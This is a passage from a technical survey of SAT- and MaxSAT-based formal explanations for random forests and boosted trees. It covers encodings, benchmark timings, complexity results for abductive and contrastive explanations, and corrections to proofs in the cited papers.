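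The prediction changes if any rival beats j. With K classes, the direct approach needs K − 1 of these constraints, joined by "or". For the *letter* dataset, which has 26 classes, it would need 25 networks with 200 inputs each. Izza and Marques-Silva use only two networks for any number of classes, one with bound n for the rivals before j and one with bound n + 1 for those after it.

Instead of the votes of one particular rival, each network has n empty slots S₁ to Sₙ. A selector variable pₖ fills the slots with the votes of class k:

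pₖ → (Sₜ ↔ Vₜₖ), for every tree t

The solver must set exactly one selector to true for each network. But a counterexample needs only one winning rival, so the other network must be able to pass without one. For this purpose each network has a dummy rival that makes all its slots true, with selector p₀ in the first network and pⱼ in the second. The complete rules are

exactly one of p₀, p₁, …, pⱼ₋₁ is true

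exactly one of pⱼ, pⱼ₊₁, …, p_K is true

¬p₀ ∨ ¬pⱼ

If the Iris forest predicts versicolor (class 2), the first network selects either the dummy or setosa, and the second selects either the dummy or virginica. The last rule prevents both networks from selecting the dummy, so at least one real class must beat versicolor.

### Two classes and ties

With two classes every tree that doesn't vote for j votes for the rival, so counting the rival's votes is enough. A rival that loses ties needs more than half the votes, and one that wins ties needs at least half. Since votes are whole numbers, the thresholds are

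floor(n/2) + 1, if the rival loses ties

ceil(n/2), if the rival wins ties

where floor rounds down and ceil rounds up. A rival facing 100 trees needs 51 votes in the first case and 50 in the second. With three trees it needs two in both cases, because three votes for two classes cannot tie.

In their 2026 paper, Izza and colleagues print floor(n/2) for the second case instead of ceil(n/2). The two are equal when n is even, so the slip doesn't affect a forest of 100 trees, but for odd n floor(n/2) is one vote too low. With three trees, a rival with one vote would count as the winner. If the forest voted two to one for the class that loses ties, the patient would then be a counterexample to their own prediction, and the deletion algorithm would keep every feature. In the paper's worked Iris example, the vote constraint mistakenly requires two votes for setosa, the predicted class, when it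 should count a rival's votes.

### The heart-disease forest in full

The forest from the first section is small enough to write out. Let a stand for blocked arteries, g for good circulation, c for chest pain and w for a weight above 75. Yₜ and Nₜ mean that tree t votes Yes or No. The ten leaves give ten path clauses:

- Tree 1: a ∧ c → Y₁; a ∧ ¬c → N₁; ¬a → N₁
- Tree 2: g → N₂; ¬g ∧ w → Y₂; ¬g ∧ ¬w → N₂
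- Tree 3: g ∧ a → Y₃; g ∧ ¬a → N₃; ¬g ∧ c → Y₃; ¬g ∧ ¬c → N₃

The one-vote rule adds Yₜ ∨ Nₜ and ¬Yₜ ∨ ¬Nₜ for each tree. The forest predicts Yes for the patient, so a counterexample needs at least two votes for No. With three trees, this takes three clauses and no network: N₁ ∨ N₂, N₁ ∨ N₃ and N₂ ∨ N₃. The 19 clauses so far form the hard part of the formula. The patient's values are a, ¬g, c and ¬w, and the deletion algorithm can remove any of them.

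Suppose only a and c remain fixed. The solver then finds a contradiction in six steps.

| Step | Clause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ∧ c → Y₁ | Tree 1 votes Yes |
| 2 | ¬Y₁ ∨ ¬N₁ | Tree 1 does not vote No |
| 3 | N₁ ∨ N₃ | Tree 3 must vote No |
| 4 | ¬Y₃ ∨ ¬N₃ | Tree 3 does not vote Yes |
| 5 | g ∧ a → Y₃ | Circulation cannot be good |
| 6 | ¬g ∧ c → Y₃ | Tree 3 votes Yes, which contradicts step 4 |

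The formula is unsatisfiable, so blocked arteries and chest pain guarantee the prediction. The solver establishes this by propagation alone, without guessing any values. If the algorithm frees a as well, the formula becomes satisfiable. One solution sets a, g and w to false, which makes N₁ and N₂ true. It describes a patient with chest pain, poor circulation, clear arteries and a weight of at most 75.

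RFxpl keeps the same solver running between queries. Only the fixed feature values change, so the solver can reuse clauses it has already derived about the forest.

### How large the formula becomes

A tree with L leaves contributes L path clauses, and a leaf at depth d gives a clause with at most d + 1 literals, one for each test on the path and one for the vote. The published formula sizes agree with this count. The datasets *threeOf9* and *xd6* both have nine yes-or-no features and two classes, but the *threeOf9* forest has 920 nodes and the *xd6* forest has 8,288. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has tests, so the *xd6* forest has 3,684 more leaves. Its formula also has 3,684 more clauses, 8,394 against 4,710. Both formulas have 2,922 variables and about 4,200 clauses besides the path clauses, nearly all of them for counting the votes of 100 trees.

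On *letter*, the selectors avoid the need for 23 additional networks. Even at that size, these networks would take about 97,000 clauses, more than the 68,148 in the whole published formula. They would actually be larger, since they would have twice as many inputs.

Izza and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the number of clauses is linear in the size of a tree but the number of literals is exponential, which they attribute to enumerating combinations of features across the branches. The count above contradicts this, because the encoding enumerates the paths already in the tree, not combinations of features. A tree with L leaves and depth d needs at most L × (d + 1) literals for its paths. Since d is smaller than L, this is at most L², and for a full tree it is L × (log₂ L + 1).

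For a full tree, the formula grows exponentially with the depth d, because the tree has 2ᵈ leaves. A depth of 3 gives 8 clauses with 32 literals, a depth of 6 gives 64 with 448, and a depth of 8 gives 256 with 2,304. The number of clauses grows only as fast as the tree itself, so a deep tree with few leaves has a small formula. Whether solvers can handle deep forests depends on how hard the formulas are as well as on their length.

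### Running times

Izza and Marques-Silva tested RFxpl on 32 public datasets with 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8. They had tried between 30 and 200 trees and found that 100 gave the best accuracy, which ranged from 76% to 100%. They explained 8,746 instances on a laptop with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory.

Computing an AXp took less than a second on average for 29 of the 32 datasets. The exceptions were *karhunen* (2.78 seconds), *letter* (1.61) and *vowel* (1.15). The slowest single explanation, also on *karhunen*, took 14.64 seconds. These times are good for a problem that is D^P-complete in the worst case, but they apply to majority voting, not to scikit-learn's voting rule.

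The 2021 paper describes how to compute CXps but gives no times for them. Izza and colleagues reported these times in 2026 for 31 of the same datasets, leaving out *letter*. The highest average was 0.87 seconds, on *karhunen* and *vowel*. The table combines both sets of results for some of the harder and easier datasets. Sizes and times are averages, with times in seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Clauses | AXp size | AXp time | CXp size | CXp time | Anchor time |
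|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 | 28.15 |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 68,148 | 8 | 1.61 | – | – | 2.48 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 1.67 |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 64,187 | 23.2 | 0.93 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 28.13 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 66,776 | 6.0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 28,284 | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.21 | 6.18 |
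| sonar | 60 | 2 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 | 23.02 |

The time needed to compute an AXp depends more on the number of classes than on the number of features. *Sonar* has 60 features and takes 0.09 seconds per AXp, while *vowel* has 13 and takes over a second. Formula length doesn't predict the time well either, since *magic* and *letter* have nearly the same number of clauses but their times differ by a factor of eleven. With two classes, the solver only has to compare one class's votes with a fixed threshold, but with many classes it also has to search for another class that could win.

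The CXps are much shorter than the AXps. They took longer to compute on several easy datasets, but the two sets of times come from experiments years apart, so differences of a tenth of a second mean little. Izza and colleagues also computed CXps of the smallest possible size. These average 1.79 features and take 1.55 seconds to compute, compared with 3 features and 0.31 seconds for ordinary CXps.

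RFxpl was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of the 8,746 instances, and Anchor's average time was 14 times as long. The instances on which Anchor was faster come mostly from a few datasets. They make up 34% of the instances in *vowel* and 30% in *letter*, both of which have many classes.

The comparison answers the objection that exact explanations must be too slow to use, because on forests of this size they take less time than Anchor, a popular heuristic. Izza and Marques-Silva claim only this, and say they are comparing scalability, not the accuracy of the explanations. Anchor samples until its precision estimate is good enough, so its time depends on the precision and confidence the user demands. As a black-box method, it can also explain a neural network or a much larger forest in the same way. A SAT solver's time can rise steeply with the size of the forest, and tests with a single number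 of trees cannot show how steeply.

The same clauses can also be used to test a forest for fairness. Izza and colleagues put two copies of the forest into one formula, require the two inputs to agree on everything except protected attributes such as race or gender, and require the predictions to differ. Any solution is a pair of people whom the forest treats differently because of those attributes alone. They found such pairs for forests trained on *adult*, *compas* and *ricci*, a dataset on public-sector employment, but proved that none exist for *german*. Each check took less than half a second, including the encoding. But the result for *german* may not be much evidence of fairness. That forest's accuracy is 70.0%, the same as the share of good credit risks in the dataset, so it may give everyone the same answer, and any model that does so passes the test automatically.

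### Forests as stand-ins for other models

Some models have no practical encoding. To explain them, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021) propose in *ASTERYX* to use a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original near one instance. They sample inputs around the instance, label each with the original model's prediction and train a small random forest on these labelled inputs. They then encode the forest and list its AXps and CXps with standard SAT tools.

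The encoding is for binary features and two classes, 0 and 1. Each tree t has one variable yₜ for its output. A tree outputs 1 exactly when the input follows none of the paths to a leaf labeled 0, so yₜ is equivalent to the conjunction of the negations of those paths. The forest outputs 1 if at least half of the yₜ are true.

In the paper's example, a neural network predicts from 16 votes in the US Congress whether a member is a Democrat or a Republican. The surrogate has three trees. For the member in question, two of them output 0, for Democrat, because of the value 0 on two votes, one about a freeze on physicians' fees and the other about aid to El Salvador. These two values fix the output of two trees, which is a majority, and neither value is enough alone, so together they form an AXp of the surrogate. No change to the other 14 votes can change the surrogate's prediction to Republican.

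The neural network could still do so. The solver's proof covers every input that matches the two values, but it applies only to the surrogate, which imitates the network with 91.66% accuracy near this member. Boumazouza and colleagues report agreement of around 95% in general. A single disagreement among the matching inputs can break the guarantee. The proof is an even less reliable guide to the network far from the instance, because the AXp also covers regions where the surrogate has no training examples and nobody has measured its agreement with the network.

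A second paper, *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022), uses the method to explain binarized neural networks that recognize images of handwritten digits. Each surrogate has 10 trees with a maximum depth of 24, trained on about 200 neighboring images, and its accuracy averages between 93% and 99% depending on the digit. A tree trained on 200 images can have at most 200 leaves, far fewer than the almost 17 million in a full tree of depth 24. The largest formula in the experiment has only 7,694 clauses.

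Listing every CXp was harder than building the formula, which took about a second. For the digit 5, an image had 99,174 CXps on average, and some searches hit the ten-minute limit. As Boumazouza and colleagues note, nobody can read that many, so a user would need a way to rank them.

Binarized neural networks also have an exact propositional encoding. If the encoding is small enough for a solver, a single entailment check can determine whether an explanation from the surrogate also holds for the network.

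## 2021–2026: The complexity of finding and checking explanations

RFxpl usually explains a prediction in under a second, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every forest. In the paper that introduced RFxpl, Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a set of features is an AXp of a majority-vote forest is D^P-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any in D^P, which includes all of NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

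### The proof for majority-vote forests

Membership in D^P follows from the definition of an AXp, which combines a coNP condition (the set guarantees the prediction) with an NP condition (every feature in it is needed). The certificate for the NP condition is a list of at most m counterexamples, one for each feature in the set. Running the forest on each counterexample checks the certificate.

The hardness proof starts from formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF is a disjunction of terms, and a term is a conjunction of literals, as in (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃). An implicant of a formula is a term that, when true, makes the formula true whatever values the other variables have. An implicant is prime if removing any literal stops it from being an implicant. Deciding whether a given term is a prime implicant of a given DNF was already known to be D^P-complete.

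A short argument shows why. The standard D^P-complete problem takes two sets of clauses, F and G, and asks whether F is satisfiable and G is not. The negation of a set of clauses is a DNF. Now take a new variable a, add it to every term of ¬G, and add ¬a to every term of ¬F. The result is the DNF

φ = (a ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬F)

The term a is an implicant of φ exactly when G is unsatisfiable. The empty term is an implicant exactly when both F and G are unsatisfiable. So a is a prime implicant exactly when G is unsatisfiable and F is satisfiable.

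Izza and Marques-Silva then turn any DNF t₁ ∨ … ∨ tₙ into a forest with the same truth table:

1. For each term tᵢ, build a tree that tests its literals one after another. The tree votes yes if all of them hold and no as soon as one fails.
2. Add n − 1 trees that have a single leaf and always vote yes.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so ties are impossible and n votes are a majority. If the DNF is true for some input, at least one term tree votes yes, and together with the constant trees this gives at least n yes votes. If the DNF is false, all n term trees vote no. The forest therefore predicts yes exactly when the DNF is true, and its size is linear in the length of the DNF.

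A term is thus a prime implicant of the DNF exactly when its variables form an AXp for an instance that satisfies the term and gets the prediction yes. The published proof does not construct this instance, but any instance that satisfies both the term and some tᵢ will do. If every tᵢ contradicts the term, no such instance exists, but then the DNF is false wherever the term holds, so the term is not an implicant.

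For (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), the construction gives two term trees and one constant tree. The first row of the table is the instance.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Tree for x₁ ∧ x₂ | Tree for ¬x₁ ∧ x₃ | Constant tree | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no | yes | no |

With x₂ and x₃ fixed at 1, the prediction is yes for both values of x₁. The last two rows give counterexamples when x₂ or x₃ is free, so {x₂, x₃} is an AXp. These two values alone satisfy neither term, and each term tree can still vote either way. The prediction stays yes because whenever one of these trees votes no, the other votes yes. A program that examined the trees one at a time would miss this. With many trees, such dependencies can involve any combination of them, which makes the check hard.

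### Recognizing an AXp and finding one

The theorem is about checking whether a proposed explanation is an AXp. To find an AXp, the deletion algorithm needs at most m calls to an NP oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves any NP problem in a single step. In practice, a SAT solver replaces the oracle.

Finding an AXp in polynomial time would prove P = NP. Given any DNF, we can add a new variable z to each term, build the corresponding forest, and choose an instance with z = 1 that satisfies one of the terms. If the original DNF is always true, the forest's prediction depends only on z, so {z} is the only AXp. Otherwise, {z} does not guarantee the prediction and is not an AXp. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding an AXp would therefore decide whether the DNF is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

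The theorem concerns the worst case and does not predict how long a solver takes on a trained forest. The proof uses forests that look nothing like those trained on data, since almost half the trees give the same output for every input and each of the others checks for a single combination of values.

Explanations are easier to find for single decision trees. A set X of features guarantees a tree's prediction if the path to every leaf with a different class has a condition on some feature in X that the instance violates. One pass over the leaves checks this, so the deletion algorithm finds an AXp in polynomial time. In a forest, a counterexample has to reach suitable leaves in many trees at once, and the conditions on all those paths have to be compatible.

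### Boosted trees, weighted votes and contrastive explanations

In 2026, Izza and colleagues stated the theorem for boosted trees and weighted-vote forests as well. Hardness carries over because majority-vote forests have polynomial-size translations into both kinds of model that preserve the predictions and therefore the AXps. Membership holds because evaluating either kind of model on a proposed counterexample still takes polynomial time. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues credit the weighted-vote case to a 2023 paper on boosted trees.

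Izza and colleagues also classify recognizing CXps as D^P-complete. Membership is again straightforward because checking that changing features in the set can alter the prediction is in NP, and checking that no proper subset allows this is in coNP. They write only that hardness follows from the theorem on AXps.

That step needs more than the theorem provides, because the forests in its proof have only yes-or-no features. For such features, recognizing a CXp is in coNP. If Y is a CXp, a counterexample that matches the instance outside Y must differ from it on every feature in Y, since otherwise a smaller set would be enough to change the decision. With two values per feature, the only such input is the instance with every feature in Y flipped. A program can run the forest on that input, and then has to check only that no proper subset of Y is enough, which is a coNP condition. *Explaining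 Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same observation to search for the smallest CXps. If the problem were D^P-complete for yes-or-no features, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

The classification is correct for features with three or more values, but it requires a separate proof. Let F and G be sets of clauses with no variables in common. Give each variable the possible values 0, 1 and 2, and let the instance have 2 everywhere. Design the forest so that the prediction changes exactly when

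all variables of G are 0 or 1, and either G is true, or all variables of F are also 0 or 1 and F is true

If G is satisfiable, changing only its variables can change the prediction, so the set of all features is not minimal. If G is unsatisfiable, the prediction changes only when every feature moves away from 2 and F is true. The set of all features is therefore a CXp exactly when F is satisfiable and G is not. A DNF of polynomial size describes the inputs that keep the prediction, and the earlier construction turns this DNF into a forest. A numerical feature with two or more thresholds has at least three intervals, so the D^P classification applies to most trained forests.

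### Smallest explanations and relevant features

Whether an instance has an AXp with at most r features is a question with two alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is", which is the form that defines the class Σ₂ᵖ. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) show in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and that the entailment check alone is coNP-complete.

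Bassan and colleagues found a gap in the hardness proof for smallest AXps. By their account, it starts from a list of clauses c₁, c₂, … and the question whether some r or fewer of them already contradict each other, which is a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Each clause receives a selector variable sᵢ, and the forest represents the DNF

(s₁ ∧ ¬c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ ¬c₂) ∨ …

The instance sets every variable to 1. Fixing a selector keeps its clause, and a set of selectors guarantees the prediction exactly when the clauses it keeps cannot all be satisfied at once. But an explanation may also fix the variables inside the clauses. For example, the four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y are unsatisfiable only when all four are present, so an explanation that uses only selectors needs four features. But the last clause produces the term s₄ ∧ x ∧ y, so {s₄, x, y} guarantees the prediction with three.

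Bassan and colleagues' replacement proof also has a problem. It starts with a DNF in which all terms but one are short, and removes every variable that does not occur in the remaining term. They argue that this takes polynomial time and preserves which parts of that term are implicants. No procedure can do this unless P = NP. If ψ is a DNF with three literals per term and a new variable z is added as the remaining term, then the empty part of that term is an implicant of ψ ∨ z exactly when ψ is always true. After the removal, z would be the only variable left, so checking whether the empty part is an implicant would be trivial, although deciding whether ψ is always true is coNP-complete.

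The original reduction can be repaired by making it useless to fix the variables inside the clauses. The new reduction replaces each such variable x with r + 1 features a₁, …, aᵣ₊₁ and another r + 1 features b₁, …, bᵣ₊₁. In the DNF, the conjunction of all the a's replaces x, and the conjunction of all the b's replaces ¬x. The DNF also gains the term ¬aᵢ ∧ ¬bⱼ for every pair i, j. The instance again sets every feature to 1.

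A counterexample can make x false by setting one of the a's to 0, or make ¬x false by setting one of the b's to 0. It cannot do both, because that would make one of the added terms true. An explanation with at most r features leaves at least one a and one b free, so a counterexample can still make either one false. Only the explanation's selectors therefore help guarantee the prediction, and the clauses they keep must be jointly unsatisfiable. The new DNF still has polynomial size, so the smallest-AXp problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

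In 2023, Huang, Cooper and colleagues studied *feature relevancy*, the problem of deciding whether a given feature occurs in any AXp. An auditor might ask this about race or gender. A feature is relevant if some weak AXp stops being one when the feature is removed, so the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ.

For majority-vote forests, relevancy is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the selectors give a short proof. Each variable x inside the clauses now has the possible values 0, 1 and 2, takes the value 2 in the instance, and gets an added term "x = 2". Each of these variables is then an AXp by itself, so no AXp contains both one of them and a selector. The remaining AXps correspond to the minimal contradictory sets of clauses, and deciding whether a clause occurs in such a set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

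It is much easier to tell whether a feature occurs in *every* AXp. A feature does so exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction, which a program can check by trying the feature's intervals one by one. In the heart-disease example, blocked arteries and chest pain both pass this test.

Deciding whether there is a CXp with at most r features is NP-complete. One proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of points in a network that touch every link. The proof gives each point a yes-or-no feature, with the value 0 in the instance, and each link a term that is true when both its ends are 0. The prediction changes once every link has an end set to 1, so the smallest CXps are the smallest vertex covers. Small CXps can still be found by brute force. With 57 yes-or-no features there are 1,596 pairs, and each pair can be tested with one run of the forest. This does not work for AXps, because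 checking even a single small set can be hard.

Bassan and colleagues also cover two quantities that popular heuristics estimate. Anchor uses sampling to estimate the share of matching inputs that keep the prediction, and computing this share exactly is #P-complete. Problems in #P ask how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as asking whether one exists. SHAP approximates feature scores called Shapley values, and computing these exactly is #P-hard.

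### A fixed number of trees

The check takes polynomial time if the number of trees is a constant k. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so if each tree has at most L leaves, there are at most Lᵏ combinations of leaves. For each combination, a program checks whether the conditions on the k paths are compatible with each other and with the fixed features. If they are, it adds up the votes or scores at those leaves. The fixed features guarantee the prediction exactly when the predicted class wins in every compatible combination.

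The heart-disease forest has trees with 3, 3 and 4 leaves, so there are 36 ways to choose one leaf from each tree. When the values for blocked arteries and chest pain are fixed, one leaf of the first tree, three of the second and two of the third remain possible, which gives six combinations. Three of these are impossible because they require contradictory values for circulation. In the other three, at least two trees vote Yes, so the forest always predicts Yes.

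The same list is also enough to answer the other questions. Each compatible combination in which the predicted class loses gives a set of features on which the instance violates the combination's conditions. The minimal sets among these are all the CXps. Only finding a smallest AXp remains hard, because it is a smallest hitting set of the CXps, and Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding one is NP-hard even for a single tree.

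| Question | One tree | Any number of trees | Fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the prediction? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Is this set an AXp? | polynomial | D^P-complete | polynomial |
| Is there an AXp with at most r features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a CXp with at most r features? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
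| Does this feature occur in some AXp? | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial |

The polynomial can still be very large because k is in the exponent. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations of leaves, and a hundred trees with 8 leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Parameterized complexity makes this distinction precise by measuring how running time depends on a chosen quantity k as well as on input size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. In the larger class XP, the exponent of n may depend on k, as in Lᵏ.

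Bassan and colleagues prove that the entailment check is coW[1]-complete with the number of trees as the parameter, so finding a counterexample is as hard as finding a *clique*, a set of k points in a network that are all linked to each other. Most researchers believe that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for finding cliques.

One direction of the proof uses a graph whose vertices are the leaves that vote against the prediction. An edge joins two leaves from different trees if their conditions are compatible. Conditions that are pairwise compatible are also jointly compatible, so a counterexample corresponds to a clique with leaves from a majority of the trees.

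The other direction encodes a clique problem as a forest. A network's points are divided into k groups, and the task is to pick one point from each group so that every two chosen points are linked. The features encode the chosen points in binary. For each pair of groups, one tree votes 1 if the two chosen points are linked, and trees with constant output ensure that the prediction changes only if all the pair trees vote 1. The number of trees depends only on k, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for forests would also find cliques.

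Small trees don't make the problem easier if there are many of them. Deciding whether a DNF with three literals per term is always true is coNP-complete, and each tree in the forest for such a DNF has at most four leaves. Ordyniak and colleagues had already published hardness results for majority-vote forests of constant-size trees in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), the conference version of their 2025 paper. Bassan and colleagues extended these results to weighted votes and more kinds of explanation. They also showed that having few models helps when the models are trees, but not when they are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The entailment check is coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear classifiers.

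If both the number of trees and the number of leaves are small, the check is fixed-parameter tractable, since Lᵏ then depends only on the parameters. For two classes and yes-or-no features, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that it is enough to bound only the number of trees and, in each tree, the number of leaves of the rarer class. A tree with 3 Yes leaves and 500 No leaves would therefore count as small. Their result also covers smallest AXps.

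The algorithm translates the forest into a Boolean circuit and applies a general theorem about circuits with a simple structure. Its running time depends on a measure of that structure, which can be as large as 3 · 2ˢ, where s is the number of rarer-class leaves in the whole forest. For ten trees with four such leaves each, the measure can exceed three trillion. The result shows what is possible in principle but is unlikely to lead to a usable program.

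Bassan and colleagues recommend using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Their bounds support this for exhaustive enumeration: 800 leaves divided among 4 trees give 1.6 billion combinations, compared with about 10⁹⁰ for 100 trees. But a SAT solver does not enumerate combinations, and RFxpl works well with 100 trees, the number that gave the best accuracy in its tests. The advice is therefore weak for anyone with a good solver, and following it may reduce accuracy.

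### Guarantees that hold with a certain probability

An AXp tolerates no exceptions, which can make it long. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study what happens to the complexity if a guarantee only has to hold with probability δ. For an instance v, a set S of features then qualifies if

Pr[κ(z) = κ(v), given that z matches v on S] ≥ δ

where z is a random input. They call this the local version. The global version averages the same probability over all instances v, so it describes the model's general behavior instead of a single decision. With δ = 1 and every input possible, the local version is an ordinary weak AXp.

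Below δ = 1, the local version loses the monotonicity that the deletion algorithm relies on, because fixing more of an instance's features can make its prediction less likely. For example, the three-tree forest for (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) predicts yes for the instance (1, 1, 0). If all eight inputs are equally likely, the forest predicts yes with probability 1/2. Fixing x₃ at 0 lowers this to 1/4, since only one of the four remaining inputs gets a yes. A set can therefore fail the check even when one of its subsets passes, and a single pass of deletions may stop at a set that isn't minimal.

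In the global version, fixing a feature never lowers the average. For the same forest, knowing x₃ raises the average from 0.5 to 0.625, because the gains on some instances exceed the losses on others. Deletion works again if a program can compute the probabilities. Bassan, Huang and Katz draw the random inputs from a fixed dataset, so computing a probability only requires counting rows. Under that assumption, they find minimal global explanations of tree ensembles in polynomial time, while finding minimal local ones remains NP-hard. They also approximate the smallest global explanation to within a constant factor and prove that no bounded approximation is possible for the smallest local one.

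These are the most favorable results in this line of work, but they concern global explanations rather than explanations of individual decisions. A minimal global explanation lists the features that usually determine the model's predictions on one dataset. It guarantees nothing about inputs outside that dataset, and because it holds only on average, it may not explain a particular patient's diagnosis.

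## 2022–2026: Summed scores as MaxSAT objectives

Boosted trees are harder to explain in practice than majority-vote forests because their leaves hold decimal scores instead of single votes, although both problems are D^P-complete and so equally hard in the worst case. In 2022 Ignatiev and colleagues moved the comparison of scores out of the formula and into the objective that a MaxSAT solver maximizes. Izza and colleagues later extended the method to weighted-vote forests, the kind that scikit-learn trains.

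### Why scores are harder to encode than votes

The networks in RFxpl stay small because votes are whole numbers. With 100 trees, a class can get at most 100 votes, so a network with 100 outputs can represent every possible count.

For boosted trees, let the variable Lᵣ be true if the input reaches leaf r, and let wᵣ be the score at that leaf. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, a rival catches up with the predicted class if

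Σ wᵣLᵣ over the rival's leaves ≥ Σ wᵣLᵣ over the predicted class's leaves

This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a cardinality constraint in which each variable has its own weight. With 50 trees per class and eight leaves per tree, it has 800 weighted variables. Sums of long decimals rarely coincide, so a network with one output for every possible total could need 8¹⁰⁰ outputs. Adding the scores in binary takes far fewer clauses, but the solver can infer little until it has set most of the variables. A model with 11 classes needs ten of these constraints, one for each rival class.

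The method of Ignatiev and colleagues has no such constraint. The hard clauses describe only the trees, and for each rival the solver looks for an input that matches the fixed features and maximizes

(score of the rival) − (score of the predicted class)

If the maximum is negative, the rival scores below the predicted class on every matching input. If it is negative for every rival, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. If it is zero or more for any rival, the input that achieves it is a counterexample, even if a third class scores higher still, because the predicted class does not have the single highest score. A tie counts as a counterexample, as in the SMT encoding.

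A set of features is a weak AXp exactly when all these maxima are negative. The paper's corollary states this for AXps, which is wrong because an AXp must also be minimal. Fixing every feature makes all the maxima negative (unless the instance itself is a tie), yet the set of all features is rarely minimal. The deletion algorithm ensures minimality by removing features that aren't needed.

### The Iris model as a MaxSAT problem

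The hard clauses reuse the threshold and interval variables of the forest encoding. Each leaf variable is equivalent to the conjunction of the conditions on its path, and exactly one leaf variable per tree must be true. When several trees contain the same path, the encoding uses one variable for it and adds up the leaf scores. XGBoost often produces such repetitions. For example, the six Iris trees have 18 leaves but only 11 different paths.

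| Variable | Path | Class | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | petal length < 2.45 | setosa | 0.72284 |
| L₂ | petal length ≥ 2.45 | setosa | −0.41527 |
| L₃ | sepal width < 2.95, petal width < 1.7 | versicolor | 0.36131 |
| L₄ | sepal width < 2.95, petal width ≥ 1.7 | versicolor | −0.18947 |
| L₅ | sepal width < 2.95, petal length < 4.85 | versicolor | 0.27994 |
| L₆ | sepal width < 2.95, petal length ≥ 4.85 | versicolor | −0.11330 |
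| L₇ | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length < 3 | versicolor | −0.40355 |
| L₈ | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length ≥ 3 | versicolor | −0.06659 |
| L₉ | petal length < 4.75 | virginica | −0.41645 |
| L₁₀ | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | virginica | 0.16249 |
| L₁₁ | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | virginica | 0.72452 |

Suppose the model predicts setosa and the rival is versicolor. The objective is versicolor's score minus setosa's:

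0.36131 L₃ − 0.18947 L₄ + 0.27994 L₅ − 0.11330 L₆ − 0.40355 L₇ − 0.06659 L₈ − 0.72284 L₁ + 0.41527 L₂

Soft clauses need positive weights, so the negative terms have to change form. Since ¬L is 1 when L is 0 and vice versa,

−w · L = w · ¬L − w

A penalty of 0.72284 for reaching L₁ thus becomes a reward of 0.72284 for avoiding it, minus a constant. The objective turns into eight soft clauses, each a single literal with a weight:

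(¬L₁, 0.72284), (L₂, 0.41527), (¬L₇, 0.40355), (L₃, 0.36131), (L₅, 0.27994), (¬L₄, 0.18947), (¬L₆, 0.11330), (¬L₈, 0.06659)

If all eight could hold at once, versicolor would lead by the sum of the positive terms, 0.36131 + 0.27994 + 0.41527 = 1.05652. Every soft clause that fails reduces this lead by its weight. Calling the total weight of the failed clauses the cost, we get

versicolor − setosa = 1.05652 − cost

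so the largest lead corresponds to the smallest cost.

With petal length fixed at 1.4 and the other features free, the scores from the first section give a maximum lead over setosa of 0.64125 − 0.72284 = −0.08159 for versicolor and −0.41645 − 0.72284 = −1.13929 for virginica. Both are negative, so this petal length alone guarantees a prediction of setosa.

### How the solver finds the maximum

Ignatiev and colleagues used RC2, a core-guided MaxSAT solver. It first requires every soft clause to hold. If that is impossible, its SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which here is a set of soft clauses and fixed feature values that contradict the hard clauses. At least one soft clause in the core must fail, so RC2 adds the smallest weight among them to a running total. It then relaxes the core so that one of its soft clauses can fail without adding to the total again, and reruns the SAT solver.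 Once the formula is satisfiable, the total is the minimum weight of soft clauses that must fail.

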